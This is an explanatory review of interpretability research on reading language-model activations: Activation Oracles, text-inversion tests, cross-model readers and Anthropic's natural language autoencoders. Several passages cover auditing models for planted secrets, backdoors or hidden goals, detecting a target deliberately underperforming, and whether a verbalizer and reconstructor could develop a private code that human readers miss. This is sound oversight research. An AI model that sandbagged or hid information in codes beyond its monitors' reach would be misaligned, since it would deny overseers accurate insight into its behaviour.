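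They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". Some copies gave hints, while others refused to help. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the same training questions every time, and compared these oracles with one trained on the original Qwen3-8B. The clearest results came from copies that gave hints and had trained on nothing but the game:

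| Oracle's training activations came from | Names the exact word | Names the word or something close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The 94% isn't comparable with the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported, because the models, words and prompts all differ. Some of these activations also came from replies full of hints, so an oracle might have guessed the word from those. But all three kinds of oracle had the same hints, so guessing can't explain why the oracle with the matching word did so much worse.

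In another test, one model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle from the "leaf" copy gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle from the "moon" copy did the reverse. The failure therefore depends on the oracle's training, not on how readable the model is.

Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on activations from the oracles' own late layers, and the probes identified the secret word far more often than chance. When they removed the oracle's added weights from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the correct word recovered more than when they removed them from other layers. The oracle seems to receive the information but fail to express it in its answer.

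One possible explanation is that all the activations the oracle learned from contained a trace of "leaf". The trace didn't help it answer any questions, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it. If so, a trait that is always present in a model would be the hardest for that model's own oracle to report.

The evidence is limited to one base model and five words. Every oracle did worse on the copies that refused to help, and the differences between the oracles were smaller. Bersia and Gaintseva also used secrets that people had planted, and they don't know whether backdoors or hidden goals would produce the same effect.

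An investigator who has a version of the model from before it learned the secret can train the oracle on that version, as Karvonen and colleagues did, but an outside auditor may have only the finished model. Asking the oracle the same question ten times might not help, because the oracles with blind spots were often confident in a wrong word. An auditor could use a probe to find "leaf" in the oracle's activations, but only if they already suspected that was the word.

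## Readers tested without the activations, and on a different model

When an Activation Oracle answers correctly, it may have found the answer in the target model's state, or it may have worked out what text the target was reading and answered from that. Researchers call recovering the input text from activations "text inversion." *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes it as a major frustration in evaluating oracles, because an oracle that only recovers the text can score as well as one that reads the target's state.

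Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how far text inversion could explain the success of earlier readers. They call information about a model privileged if people can get it by inspecting the model's internal state but not from outside, such as by prompting. For example, a model may process the text "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". Most language models know that New Zealand uses the dollar, but which currency this particular model thinks the country uses is a fact about the model that can't be determined from the text alone.

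### The same questions without the activations

The team tested two kinds of reader, each of which started as a copy of its target model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. One kind was trained on the LatentQA data and received the activations of every token in a text. The other, Patchscopes, had no further training and received a single activation.

The questions came from a test that earlier papers had used to show these readers work. The target processes a short text, such as the one about the coin, and the reader has to name the official currency. For other questions, it has to name the country a food comes from, the position or sport an athlete plays, the company that developed a product, or the constellation a star belongs to. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens.

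The team then gave an ordinary copy of the model the same questions and the text, but no activations. This text-only baseline shows how well a reader could answer without learning anything about the target.

| Question | Llama reader | Llama with only the text | Ministral reader | Ministral with only the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
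| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The scores above are for the trained readers. Patchscopes averaged only 0.38 for Llama and 0.27 for Ministral, even though it had one attempt per layer of the reader and passed if any attempt contained the answer. When the team reran the Llama test with the computations run in sequence instead of in parallel, Patchscopes' average rose to 0.49, so small differences in its scores mean little.

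The trained Llama reader beat the text-only baseline on both questions about athletes, by more than chance would explain. It might have used information from the target, but LatentQA training also teaches a reader to answer briefly, and an ordinary chat model may need more than 20 tokens to reach its answer. Ministral's reader was slightly better than its baseline on positions and worse on sports, so the advantage isn't consistent.

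These results reveal a problem with the test more than with the readers. A reader can't see the text, so it must get some information from the activations to score 0.64. But the test can't show whether the reader found "dollar" in the activations or only "New Zealand", because Llama can infer the dollar from New Zealand by itself. A high score therefore shows that the activations still contain the input, but not that the reader can report anything the target has added to it.

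### Recovering the text and answering from it

Readers can answer from recovered text only if the text can be recovered from the activations. To test whether it can, Millicent Li and colleagues ran Llama on 8.8 million passages and trained a second copy of Llama to write out each passage from its activations at layer 15. They then applied this copy to the texts about currencies, athletes and so on, which were unlike its training passages.

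It recovered these texts almost word for word when given the activations of every token. Its BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, was 95 out of 100. With only the last token's activation, the best trained model scored 13. Its reconstructions usually kept the structure of a sentence but often got the names wrong. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

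An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the recovered texts. When the texts were recovered from all the activations, it averaged 0.64, the same as the trained reader. It did worse on the two questions about athletes, better on food, and about the same on the rest.

Answering from text recovered from a single activation did about as well as Patchscopes or better on three of the six questions, and much worse on the other three. But Patchscopes had many attempts at each question. When the team took the activation from just one layer and inserted it at just one layer, Patchscopes scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and answering from the recovered text did better on five of the six questions.

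So a reader could get its scores by text inversion, but this doesn't prove that it does. It might instead use the target's own conclusion whenever it finds one. Both methods give the same answer as long as the reader and the target have learned the same facts, and a reader that starts as a copy of the target has already learned everything the target has.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

To separate the two routes, the team taught the target things that the reader didn't know. They made up 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. There are three versions of this dataset, called PersonaQA:

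| | Ordinary | Shuffled | Fantasy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country | Pakistan | France | Veloria |
| Drink | Kashmiri chai | Pisco sour | High Mountain Martini |
| Sport | Cricket | Skiing | Zephyrball |
| Board game | Scrabble | Ticket to Ride | Lexical Read |

A reader can guess many of the answers from the name in the ordinary version. Those guesses are mostly wrong in the shuffled version, and in the fantasy version the reader has nothing to base a guess on.

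Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, about 36,000 texts per version. The team trained a separate copy of Llama on each version to serve as a target. The readers were given none of the texts. In the test, the target processed only a sentence like "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The reader received the target's activations and had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for".

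The team also checked that the target had learned the fantasy facts. When it had to complete sentences like "Gravos Brixuna is from", its accuracy ranged from 50% for board games to 92% for music. The original Llama got none right.

The table gives the trained reader's accuracy alongside the text-only baseline. In the fourth column, the target had learned the shuffled facts, but the team scored the reader's answers against the ordinary facts.

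| Attribute | Ordinary, text only | Ordinary, reader | Shuffled, marked against the ordinary facts | Shuffled, marked against what the target learned | Fantasy, reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Music | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
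| Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

When the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the reader still tended to give the country that his name suggests. So although the reader named 72% of the countries in the ordinary version, twice as many as the text-only baseline, that result alone doesn't show that it found the biographies in the target's activations. Ministral's reader named every country correctly in the ordinary version and 1% of them in the shuffled one.

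The reader gave the ordinary country for 72% of people when the target had learned it, and for 94% when the target had learned the shuffled facts. So if a person's ordinary country is Pakistan, the reader's answer of "Pakistan" multiplies the odds that the target learned "Pakistan" by 0.72/0.94, or about 0.77. If anything, the answer is slight evidence against the target having learned it.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled facts, with 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games. Its repeated attempts probably explain this. If one guess has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 32 independent guesses is right is

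1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28

As a check, the team asked an ordinary Llama the same questions as many times, without any activations. It scored 0.19 on both.

The team also trained a reader on a larger set of fantasy biographies and gave it activations from a Llama that had not been trained on anything about Veloria or Zephyrball. An accurate reader would have found none of these facts in the activations. The trained reader was right 27% of the time on average, and Patchscopes, using the same Llama with the biographies added to its training, was right 37% of the time. When the target had been trained on the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%. The comparison is rough, because the readers had been trained on facts about the people in one test but not in the other. Each attribute also had at most ten possible values, so a reader whose training included those values could often guess correctly. Still,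 there is no sign that either reader benefited from the target's training on the facts.

A reader can also repeat an answer suggested by the question. When the team asked about the New Zealand coin and added that the official currency must be the shekel, the trained reader answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

### What the zeros leave open

PersonaQA is better evidence about the readers than the test with currencies and athletes, because the reader's knowledge and the target's lead to different answers. But the zeros in the fantasy version could also occur because the target retrieves a person's country only when the text calls for it. The target may have learned where Gravos Brixuna comes from and yet not represent it while processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna", in which case even a perfect reader would not find it.

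The team trained linear probes on the larger fantasy dataset to test whether the activations contained the information. The probes were right 25% of the time on average, about the same as the trained reader. They may have been too weak, since they were trained on only 160 people and each activation has 4,096 numbers. But without a probe that clearly succeeds, nobody can say that the readers missed information that was there.

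The shuffled version is more damaging, because the reader gave specific wrong answers. Whatever the activations contained, an accurate reader would have named the country the target had learned or answered that the country was unclear. The new biographies may not have erased the target's old associations, and the reader may have picked up a lingering link between the name and Pakistan. It would then have been reading something in the activations, but its answer would still mislead anyone who wanted to know what the target had learned about Mohammad Aziz.

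In one of the team's smaller experiments, the reader did get some information from its target. The target had learned shuffled facts about a set of people, while the reader had learned the ordinary facts about the same people. The target received a description of a person with the shuffled country, food and other facts, followed by "Their name is". Using activations from the target's last two layers, the reader produced part of the right name in 14% of cases, but never the full name. When the target had also learned the ordinary facts, the reader never produced even part of the right name, so the difference must come from the activations. But the target was about to write the first name after that prompt, and Millicent Li and colleagues say the logit lens would be a better tool for this.

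Later readers have done better on tests of this kind. For example, the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues tested on Taboo sometimes named a secret word that only the target had learned. So although *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* gives good reason to distrust the earlier readers and the tests used to promote them, it doesn't show that activations contain nothing for a reader to find.

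### A reader from another model family

A reader that is a copy of the target has the same knowledge, so its correct answers are hard to interpret, and it may have the same faults. A model from another company would be more independent, if it could make sense of the target's activations.

Millicent Li and colleagues tried this by training Ministral to read Llama's activations. They used only layer 15. These are its scores on the questions about currencies, athletes and so on, next to those of a Llama reader on the same layer:

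| Question | Llama reading Llama | Ministral reading Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Currency | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Food's country | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Product's company | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Star's constellation | 0.42 | 0.08 |

In the team's own comparison, the Llama reader scored 0.41 to 0.84, but those figures are averages over 15 layers. The gap is about as wide either way. The team also tested Patchscopes across the two families, adding a step to convert Llama's activations into Ministral's format. Patchscopes scored at most 0.14, but on a single layer it did little better when Llama read its own activations.

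For a text about paella in the Balearic Islands, the Ministral reader gave Japan as the country of origin. It was much better on questions like those in its training. In one case, the target was instructed to express itself visually, with metaphors from art and design, and the reader described the target's manner as creative and artistic, with a focus on "the beauty of patterns". So the reader had learned to recognise something in Llama's activations, but not enough to answer an unfamiliar kind of question.

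The experiment covered one pair of models, one direction and one layer, and the team trained Ministral with settings meant for Llama. They suggest their training may have been inadequate and say they don't consider reading across model families impossible. They also raise a problem that better training wouldn't solve, which is how to decide which reader is right when two describe the same activation differently.

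### Does a model explain itself best?

Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They hypothesized that a model trained to explain its own computations would do so more accurately than a different model trained on the same task. They kept the target model fixed and trained only the explainer, so a model explaining "its own" computations was one that started as a copy of the target.

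In one task, the explainer receives the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature from Llama 3.1 8B and describes what activates the feature. The training answers came from a public collection of machine-written descriptions. The team tested the explainers on new features, on whole activations, and on differences between two activations. A language model scored the feature descriptions by how closely they matched the existing ones. The other scores are correlations between the real activity and the activity predicted from the description. All scores are out of 100.

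| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Qwen scored only six points below the target model on new features, so a model from another family can learn to describe them. But on whole activations, it did much worse than a method that looks up the most similar feature in the training data and repeats its description.

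Llama 3 8B, a separate model whose activations are very similar to the target's, explained the target as well as the target itself did. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did badly at first. Its score on whole activations nearly tripled after the team trained a conversion step to bring the target's activations as close as possible to the 70B model's. Explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The advantage of a copy seems to depend largely on this similarity, and not on any special knowledge that a model has of itself.

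A smaller test on Gemma 2 9B gave a similar result. At describing Gemma's features, Gemma itself scored 43, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34, and the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions scored 57. A closely related model with better general skills can therefore explain the target's features better than the target itself can.

Similarity also reduces the training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features and Qwen reached 35%. This matters because descriptions of features are expensive to produce and often wrong. When a person checked 100 of the explainer's lowest-scoring answers, only about 27% were plain errors. In one case the existing description mentioned technical terms for computational processes, but the feature was active on phrases like "rather than", which the explainer had correctly described as comparisons or contrasts.

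### Predicting what a model will do

Belinda Li and colleagues also used two tasks where they could check the answers against the target's behaviour, without having to trust a description. In the first, the target reads "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. The researchers replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer has to predict whether the output will change, and to what. It receives the text, the new activations, and where the researchers inserted them.

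In the other task, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer reads the question and the hint and predicts what the target would answer without the hint. It receives no activations. These are the percentages of completely correct predictions:

| Task | Target | Target explains itself | The same, without the activation | Other model explains it |
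| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Replaced activations | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | – | 58.1 |
| Removed hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | – | 56.7 |

Qwen and Llama were each used to explain both themselves and the other. In every comparison, the target model explained itself better than the other model did. Training was essential. Without it, Qwen made completely correct predictions about itself in 5% of cases with replaced activations and 9% with hints.

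But the self-explainer kept much of its lead when it couldn't see the activation. Qwen was right 59.9% of the time without the activation, while Llama was right 54.1% of the time with it. Seeing the activation added only about four points to Qwen's score, so most of its advantage over Llama must come from something else, probably that a copy of Qwen tends to give the same answers as Qwen. In the task with hints, a copy could do well by working out its own answer to the question and ignoring the hint.

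This helps with predicting what a model will do, but it is less useful for finding out what a particular activation contains. The same overlap in knowledge made the readers' correct answers on PersonaQA hard to interpret. The researchers removed the activation only from the self-explainers, so their results don't show how much Llama learned from Qwen's activations.

### Writing the text out for a separate model

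If similarity between activations matters so much, better conversion of activations between models should help. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) reports that small models from another family can match or beat copies of the target model as readers. Its method divides the reader's job between two models.

An adapter converts the activation of a text's last token into 64 vectors that an inverter can process like words. The inverter then reconstructs the text as well as it can, without seeing any question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, which the researchers don't train, answers questions using only the reconstructed text.

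The inverter first practises copying texts of up to 64 tokens. It then writes eight versions of each text, and the researchers score them with

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

where G is high if a version preserves the gist, D if it preserves a particular detail, and A if it contains the same names and numbers as the original. Training pushes the inverter towards higher-scoring versions and away from lower-scoring ones. The researchers repeat this for several rounds. The scores below are averages of how well Qwen3-32B could answer questions about the gist and about details, where 1 is perfect:

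| Target | Inverter | After copying practice | After one round | After the best round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Copy of the target | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Copy of the target | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 |

The two copies did better at first, but Qwen3-4B overtook both. It also beat the older readers, which were copies of the target and scored at most 0.492 for Llama and 0.516 for Mistral. Ministral's failure to read Llama therefore looks more like a problem of training and conversion than a limit on what one model can recover from another.

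Qwen3-4B's small lead over the copies may not mean much. Qwen3-32B answers the questions, judges the answers and provides most of the training rewards, so a Qwen inverter could learn to write in a way that suits that model. The older readers never trained for this judge. The later rounds also damaged the writing. In 37% of the texts that Qwen3-4B recovered from Llama, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

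A test on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes used another judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and rules for checking names, ages and sex. The inverter was a copy of Llama, so the test did not cover reading across model families. The older readers invented a patient's name in 87–99% of cases, and the new method did so in 10%. But it gave the right name in only 3%, compared with 1–9% for the others, so it mostly avoided mistakes by leaving names out. The method also lost information in preference training, which cut its accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model given no information about the patient.

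Because the recovered text is written out, a user who gets a wrong answer can check whether the text lacked the information or the second model misread it. Prior knowledge can still influence the answer. An inverter can fill a gap with the name of a plausible stadium, and a model that reads about the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards might remember who hosted them, though the user can see whether the recovered text named a host.

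Zhao and colleagues score only how much of the input text their method recovers. The method is explicitly text inversion, and an investigator usually has the text already. A perfect score would show that a different model can recover everything the target read, but not that it can report anything the target had concluded.

### Requirements for an independent reader

We can now be fairly confident that a model other than the target can learn to recover text from the target's activations. There is much less evidence that such a reader can convey privileged information. Qwen's descriptions of Llama's features come closest to showing this, but Qwen did badly when it had to describe whole activations.

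A reader can also be more or less independent of its target. Llama 3 8B reads Llama 3.1 8B's activations as well as Llama 3.1 8B reads its own, but two models this similar may well share faults. A model from another company is less likely to share them, but it needs more help to read the activations.

Even then, the two models have probably learned from much of the same text. On the shuffled version of PersonaQA, the Llama reader guessed countries from names, and Ministral's reader seems to have done the same. If readers from both companies give Pakistan as the country a target has learned for Mohammad Aziz, their agreement is weak evidence, because each could have guessed it without the activations. Agreement would be stronger evidence if neither model would give that answer from the text alone.

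Millicent Li and colleagues suggest a test based on this idea. Researchers would collect questions that the target and the reader answer differently when both see the same text, then give the reader the target's activations. If the reader's answers changed to match the target's, this would be good evidence that it was reading the target and not relying on its own knowledge. Researchers should first use a probe to check that the activations contain the target's answer. Otherwise, a failure to match would be as hard to interpret as the zeros for Gravos Brixuna.

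## Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor turns that description back into a list of numbers. Training rewards the pair for bringing the list close to the original activation, so it needs no labels. Activation Oracles, by contrast, learn from questions whose answers researchers already have, so their training never compares an answer with the activation it should describe.

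Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, after training NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. While writing their paper, they learned that Chalnev had independently arrived at almost the same design. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023, under the name Consistency Lens.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

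The verbalizer starts as a full copy of the target model. The researchers prompt it to describe an activation in four or five snippets of text. The prompt contains a placeholder, and they replace the placeholder's list of numbers with the activation before the first layer processes the prompt. The verbalizer writes its description from that one activation, without access to the target's text.

The activation usually comes from about two-thirds of the way through the target's layers, so it is unlike anything that normally enters the first layer. For the open models, the researchers also scale up the activation so that its overall magnitude is much larger than an ordinary token's. The researchers suspect this helps the activation pass through the early layers almost unchanged, until it reaches layers that can use it.

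The reconstructor is also a copy of the target, but it stops at the layer the activation came from. Its prompt presents the description as a text to be summarised. A learned conversion then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction, ĥ. Šekrst and Geld explain that the conversion is necessary because a model that has just read a description is in a different state from one reading the original text.

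The error for a single activation h is

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The researchers scale every activation to a length of 1 before comparing. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the researchers tested an NLA on just two of them:

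| Activation | Reconstruction | Error | Error from guessing the mean, (0, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.96, 0.28) | 0.08 | 1 |

The average error is 0.24, and always guessing the mean would give an error of 1, so the FVE is 0.76. The FVE would be 1 for a perfect NLA and 0 for one that always produced the mean.

An FVE of 0.76 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and that quarter could be important. For example, the activation as a whole may differ very little between a model about to write 491 and one about to write 492.

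### A warm start on Claude's guesses

A copy of the target model with no further training writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never been given an activation from a later layer in place of a word. In some of the team's early runs, the text turned into gibberish even while the FVE rose. The team therefore begins with supervised training, which they call a warm start.

The researchers cut passages off at random points, run the target model on each one, and save the last token's activation. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same passage and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One passage is about the arrest of officials in Korea in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of "Joseon", the name of a dynasty. Claude's list includes the unfinished name, the formal style of the chronicle, and the cabinet meeting that the passage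 was about to describe. The verbalizer learns to produce such a list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

Claude's list is only a guess about what the target is computing. To limit the resulting bias, the researchers used mostly ordinary text, reasoning that with chats Claude would also have to guess what an assistant character was thinking.

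The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, even though the verbalizer has learned only to imitate Claude's guesses. The guesses clearly carry information about the activations, but they can do so without being true, because anything that helps identify the passage also helps reconstruct its activation. An outside test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, found that an NLA started on implausible statements could later reconstruct activations nearly as well as one started on plausible ones.

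### Two updates in every training step

At each step of the main training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch, and the reconstructor turns them all back into numbers. The researchers then update both models.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The description is the input and the activation is the correct output, so the researchers can calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error.

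The team can't train the verbalizer this way, because its output is words. A tiny change to one weight makes some words slightly more likely, but the error depends on which words the verbalizer picks. The team therefore uses reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it received a high reward. In the version for open models, the team compares each description with others of the same activation. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the first two become more likely and the third becomes less likely.

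In full, the verbalizer's training tries to maximise

−log ‖h − ĥ‖ − β · D

where D measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word have moved from what they were after the warm start, and β sets how much this counts.

The first term doesn't favour English, or even text that has anything to do with the activation. The penalty D keeps the descriptions readable by holding them close to the style of Claude's summaries, which have short paragraphs and bold headings. It presumably also preserves some of the biases the verbalizer picked up from those summaries.

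Because of the logarithm, halving the error raises the reward by the same amount whether the error was large or small. The team added the logarithm to handle a few unusually long activations, before they began scaling every activation to the same length. In informal experiments, removing it slowed training but gave much better writing at the same FVE.

The FVE rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, and the team's NLAs ended at 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the FVE rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Reaching 0.75 took about a week, according to Kitada's (2026) slides about the method, *Anthropic が提案する LLM の内部状態を自然言語で説明可能にした Natural Language Autoencoders*. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* gives 0.752 for an NLA that reads a smaller open model, measured on text like its training data.

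### Descriptions become more informative

A rising FVE shows that the descriptions are becoming more useful for reconstructing activations. To find out whether they also become more useful to people, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests in which they knew beforehand what an activation should contain. The tests included classifying a text, detecting that a hint had influenced the target's reasoning, and recognising that the target was deliberately underperforming. A grader had to work out the answer from the NLA's description.

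Performance improved over training on all five tests for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On classification, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so it already had most of this ability after the warm start. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much for a fair comparison, but the result is a reason not to rank readers of different models by FVE.

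The researchers add that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five tests. The scores therefore can't show that an NLA reports anything beyond the text. Millicent Li and colleagues found the same problem with the questions about currencies and athletes. The researchers use the tests only to compare NLAs with each other, especially at different points in training.

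Chalnev was more pessimistic about a similar system. According to Denamganaï, its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the system could turn activations into text and back, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes were also better at classifying the same activations.

### Looking for a private code

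Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they might develop a code. For instance, the order of the verbalizer's points could pass information to the reconstructor that a person would never notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. If important information were hidden in the order or wording, a rewrite that kept only the meaning should remove it and lower the FVE.

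Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the effect didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims to make the description coherent lowered the FVE substantially, as did cutting the description to two or three sentences. The researchers don't see these larger drops as a sign of a code, because both rewrites remove content.

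That seems right, but the coherence result is still a problem for anyone who reads the descriptions as reports. Removing contradictions made reconstruction worse, even though at least one of any two contradictory claims must be false. The tests would also miss a code that depends on meaning. If the verbalizer always mentioned a chronicle when an activation had some unrelated property, that mention would survive translation into French.

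The team also checked the descriptions against sparse autoencoders. According to Kitada, they split each description into short points and looked for a matching feature active on the same activation. The agreement was strong but hard to measure precisely, because descriptions often make more specific claims than features can support. For example, a feature for Korean history might be active whether or not a passage names a particular king.

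The writing got steadily worse during training, which didn't surprise the team because the training doesn't reward good writing. The descriptions are repetitive, and quotations or brackets interrupt their phrases. The rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly the same throughout.

### Which claims to believe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these false claims by running the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages, including one about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted every claim from the NLA's text that could be checked against the passage, then judged whether it was true and how specific it was. Haiku's judgments were generally reliable but included some mistakes.

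Some claims describe the theme of a passage, such as records of the Joseon dynasty. Others name an entity, such as a historical figure called Jungjong, or give a detail, such as a supposed quotation. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. This may be partly because a theme like "Korean history" fits many more passages than a particular quotation does.

Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. One was that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source that doesn't appear in it. Others are harder to explain. For a couplet about a carrot, the NLA produced the line "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the text.

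Using the reconstructor is one way to check a claim. If a claim has no basis in the activation, deleting it from the description should have little effect on the reconstruction. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one.

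So a false claim can help the reconstructor. *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* points towards Korean records, and a reconstruction that uses this clue will probably be closer to the original activation than one without it. This may be why the false claims don't disappear with more training. The differences were also only averages and were noisy in individual passages, and the team considers the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim.

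Repetition was a more practical guide to whether a claim was true. The researchers ran the NLA separately on each of the last ten tokens of a passage and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. For example, if half of all claims are true and true claims recur twice as often as false ones, a claim that recurs has a two-in-three chance of being true.

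That is an improvement, but a smaller one than ten independent readings would give. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer reads them all, so it can repeat a mistake. Themes also tend to last for several sentences, so some of the benefit of repetition may come simply from sticking to themes.

All these results concern claims about the input text, which an investigator can usually check by reading that text. Anthropic acknowledges that mistakes about the model's reasoning are harder to catch, and advises people to read the descriptions for themes and look for independent evidence before fully trusting a finding. Its team did this in several case studies, and the independent evidence supports different parts of each reading.

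### A rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse"

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans ahead when it writes verse. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word for the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same line to Opus 4.6 and used an NLA to describe the activation at the line break. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also included a lot of invented verse.

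To test whether this state influenced the rhyme, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

where AR is the reconstructor. They then added this direction to the target's activation at the line break:

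h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5, the added part is half as long as the activation. From that strength upwards, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often, and one completion was "a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

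The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a written description into numbers that Opus 4.6 can use, and that changing the state at the line break can change the rhyme. It is weaker evidence about the verbalizer, because the reconstructor alone produces the direction. Someone could probably get a similar direction by writing a description of a poem about a rabbit by hand and changing the rabbit to a mouse. The verbalizer may have found "rabbit" in the activation, or it may have found "carrot" and "grab it" and inferred "rabbit" from them.

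The finding about Haiku 3.5 helps with this, because Lindsey and colleagues had found the planned word with other tools. In a related experiment, Fraser-Taliente's team trained an NLA at the layer where that planning happens. They replaced Haiku's whole activation at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited description, and Haiku consistently wrote "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. The planning in Opus may happen mainly at another layer, or the information may be spread over several tokens.

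Another worry is that adding "mouse" to a model's state might make it write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. The team answers with its odd-number experiment, in which the prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common, although the edit didn't name any number. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added direction may work like a new instruction in the prompt. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that it is a belief.

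### Replies in Russian to English prompts

During training, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka but written only in English. Even before the word "vodka" appeared, the NLA's descriptions of the prompt suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

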